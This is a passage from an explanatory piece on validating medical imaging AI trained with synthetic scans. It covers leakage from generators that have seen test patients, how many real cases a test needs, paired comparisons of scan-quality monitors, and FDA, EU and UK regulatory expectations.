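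The teams behind the Paris monitor, PathoDraw and the brain tumour outline checker all tested on stored scans, so their results do not reach this grade. This is common in medical AI. The FDA noted in a 2025 request for comment that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, according to Mondaq's *FDA continues focus on AI fronts*. *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…* (2026), a commentary on synthetic pictures of bowel growths, recommends a prospective study before doctors learn from them, and argues that training AI detectors on them would require much stricter validation.

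### Keeping test patients away from the generator

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a rare disease. A developer trains a generator on scans from all 100, makes 5,000 synthetic scans, and only then divides the real patients into 80 for training and 20 for testing. The diagnostic model never trains on the test patients' own scans, but it does train on synthetic scans based partly on them, and this leakage makes the test unreliable.

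Memorised test patients can substantially inflate a model's measured sensitivity. If the generator has memorised 10 of the 20 test patients, the model may catch 95% of those 10 and 70% of the rest. Its measured sensitivity would be 82.5% on average, but a hospital using it on new patients would get 70%.

Checking for copies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Haberl and colleagues found no exact replicas when they compared their synthetic bone scans with the real ones, but a generator can still pass on less obvious details, such as an unusual form of the disease that only a test patient had. The tests at outside hospitals are the most convincing part of that study because those hospitals had supplied no data to the generator.

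To prevent leakage, the developer has to divide the patients before training the generator, keeping all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. The developer also must not use the test patients to choose the generator's settings or to train any classifier that filters its output. In cross-validation, each patient is in the test set for one round, so every round needs a new generator, which takes a lot of computation. Eckardt's team apparently used the same generator in all five rounds.

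The same rule applies to simpler ways of making extra cases. Aziz and colleagues describe a study of Parkinson's disease that created extra voice samples only within the training part of each round. Accuracy was 83% to 87%, lower but more believable than what many studies report after dividing recordings at random.

Developers can't check which patients' data a general-purpose generator such as Nano Banana was trained on. The safest test scans are those taken after the generator's release or kept in a private archive that has never been online. Van Breugel's team deliberately trains a generator on the test set, which is acceptable as long as nobody uses the generator's output for training.

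### How many real cases a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of scans with severe movement. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of catching $n$ scans in a row would be $0.95^n$. The developer needs enough scans to make such a lucky run unlikely:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

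The monitor therefore has to catch 59 out of 59, each from a different patient. The Paris study's test set had 57 scans with severe movement, so even a perfect score would have fallen just short. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14%.

Demanding a perfect score is also harsh on good monitors. One that truly misses only 2% has just a 30% chance of catching all 59. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim:

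| Misses allowed | Real cases needed | Chance that a monitor with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% |

These numbers apply to each kind of hard case separately. Catching 59 scans with severe movement doesn't show that a safeguard will catch metal streaks or faint bleeds. For a finding that appears in 1 of 2,000 scans, a hospital would need about 118,000 scans to collect 59 examples, which would take nearly 12 years at 10,000 scans a year. Twelve such hospitals together could collect them in one year.

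Searching old radiology reports for the finding would be quicker, but it would turn up only cases that a radiologist noticed, so a test of subtle disease built from them alone would be too easy. The developer should also look for cases that a biopsy or follow-up scan revealed later, and go back to the earlier images.

Synthetic cases can't make up for a shortage of real ones in a test set. Testing the monitor on a thousand generated bleeds would show more precisely how it handles generated bleeds, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how it handles real ones.

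### A fair comparison

The sample-size calculation tests whether a monitor is good enough. It doesn't test whether the synthetic cases helped, because the same monitor might have done just as well without them. For that, the developer needs two monitors that differ only in the synthetic cases:

1. Set aside the test patients, preferably from other hospitals.
2. Train the first monitor on the remaining real scans with strong ordinary augmentation, including random noise, blur and contrast.
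3. Train the second monitor in the same way, with the same network and number of training steps, but add the synthetic cases.
4. Tune both with equal care, on scans that aren't in the test.
5. Choose each monitor's threshold so that it flags the same share of ordinary scans, for example 5%.
6. Run both on the same real hard cases and count the catches for each kind.
7. Repeat the training from several random starting points.

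A third monitor, trained on the real hard cases repeated many times, would also be useful. If it does as well as the second, the generator has added little beyond extra weight on cases the developer already had.

Step 5 prevents the common mistake of judging a monitor by its sensitivity alone. A monitor that flags every scan catches all the hard cases, so a gain in sensitivity means little if false alarms rise too, as they did with the synthetic microbleeds. False alarms are easy to measure because ordinary scans are plentiful. With 1,000 ordinary scans, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the monitor reports a probability rather than a flag, the developer should also check calibration, especially after balancing the training set.

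Both monitors read the same scans, so only the scans on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose there are 100 real hard cases. Both monitors catch 80 and both miss 8. The monitor with synthetic training catches 10 that the other misses, and the other catches 2 that it misses. Sensitivity is then 90% against 82%. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen by chance about 4% of the time. For a split of 9 to 3, that figure is about 15%, so a different result on one scan can change how convincing the comparison is.

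A test of a monitor meant to catch a diagnostic model's errors must also include that model. Aziz and colleagues describe a system for diabetic eye disease that sends uncertain cases to an expert. It caught 75% of the misclassified cases, but as they point out, its value also depends on how many cases the experts would have to review and how much harm the missed errors would cause.

### What regulators expect

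In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA says a company that supports its application with synthetic data should explain in full how it made the data and why they are fit for purpose. The FDA asks for information about both training and test data, and it doesn't rule out synthetic images for either.

The FDA's advice on testing is more demanding. Companies should keep test data separate from development and generally collect it from different sites. Any processing of the test data should match what the device will encounter in use, so a company would have to justify testing on clean scans with simulated faults. The FDA also warns that if all the diseased scans come from one instrument, a model can learn to recognize the instrument instead of the disease. Synthetic scans create much the same problem if the generator leaves a trace that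 the model can learn.

These recommendations are not legally binding, and they were still in draft in early October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising them is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began that month. An earlier FDA list had put them in its second tier. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI.

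In the European Union, medical AI must satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) answers questions about how the two fit together. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* explains that training, validation and test data for high-risk devices must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Clinical evidence must come from data that represent the device's intended patients and setting. These are general requirements for data, so a company using synthetic training images would need to show that the images represent real patients well enough and that the labels are right.

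The most specific European advice on synthetic data comes from Britain, where the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, convened an expert group with the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank. The resulting report, *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (PHG Foundation, 2025), is meant to help manufacturers justify synthetic data to the bodies that approve devices, but it isn't official MHRA guidance. It emphasises fidelity, representativeness and transparency, and lists questions for manufacturers to ask about where their synthetic data came from and whether the data suit the purpose.
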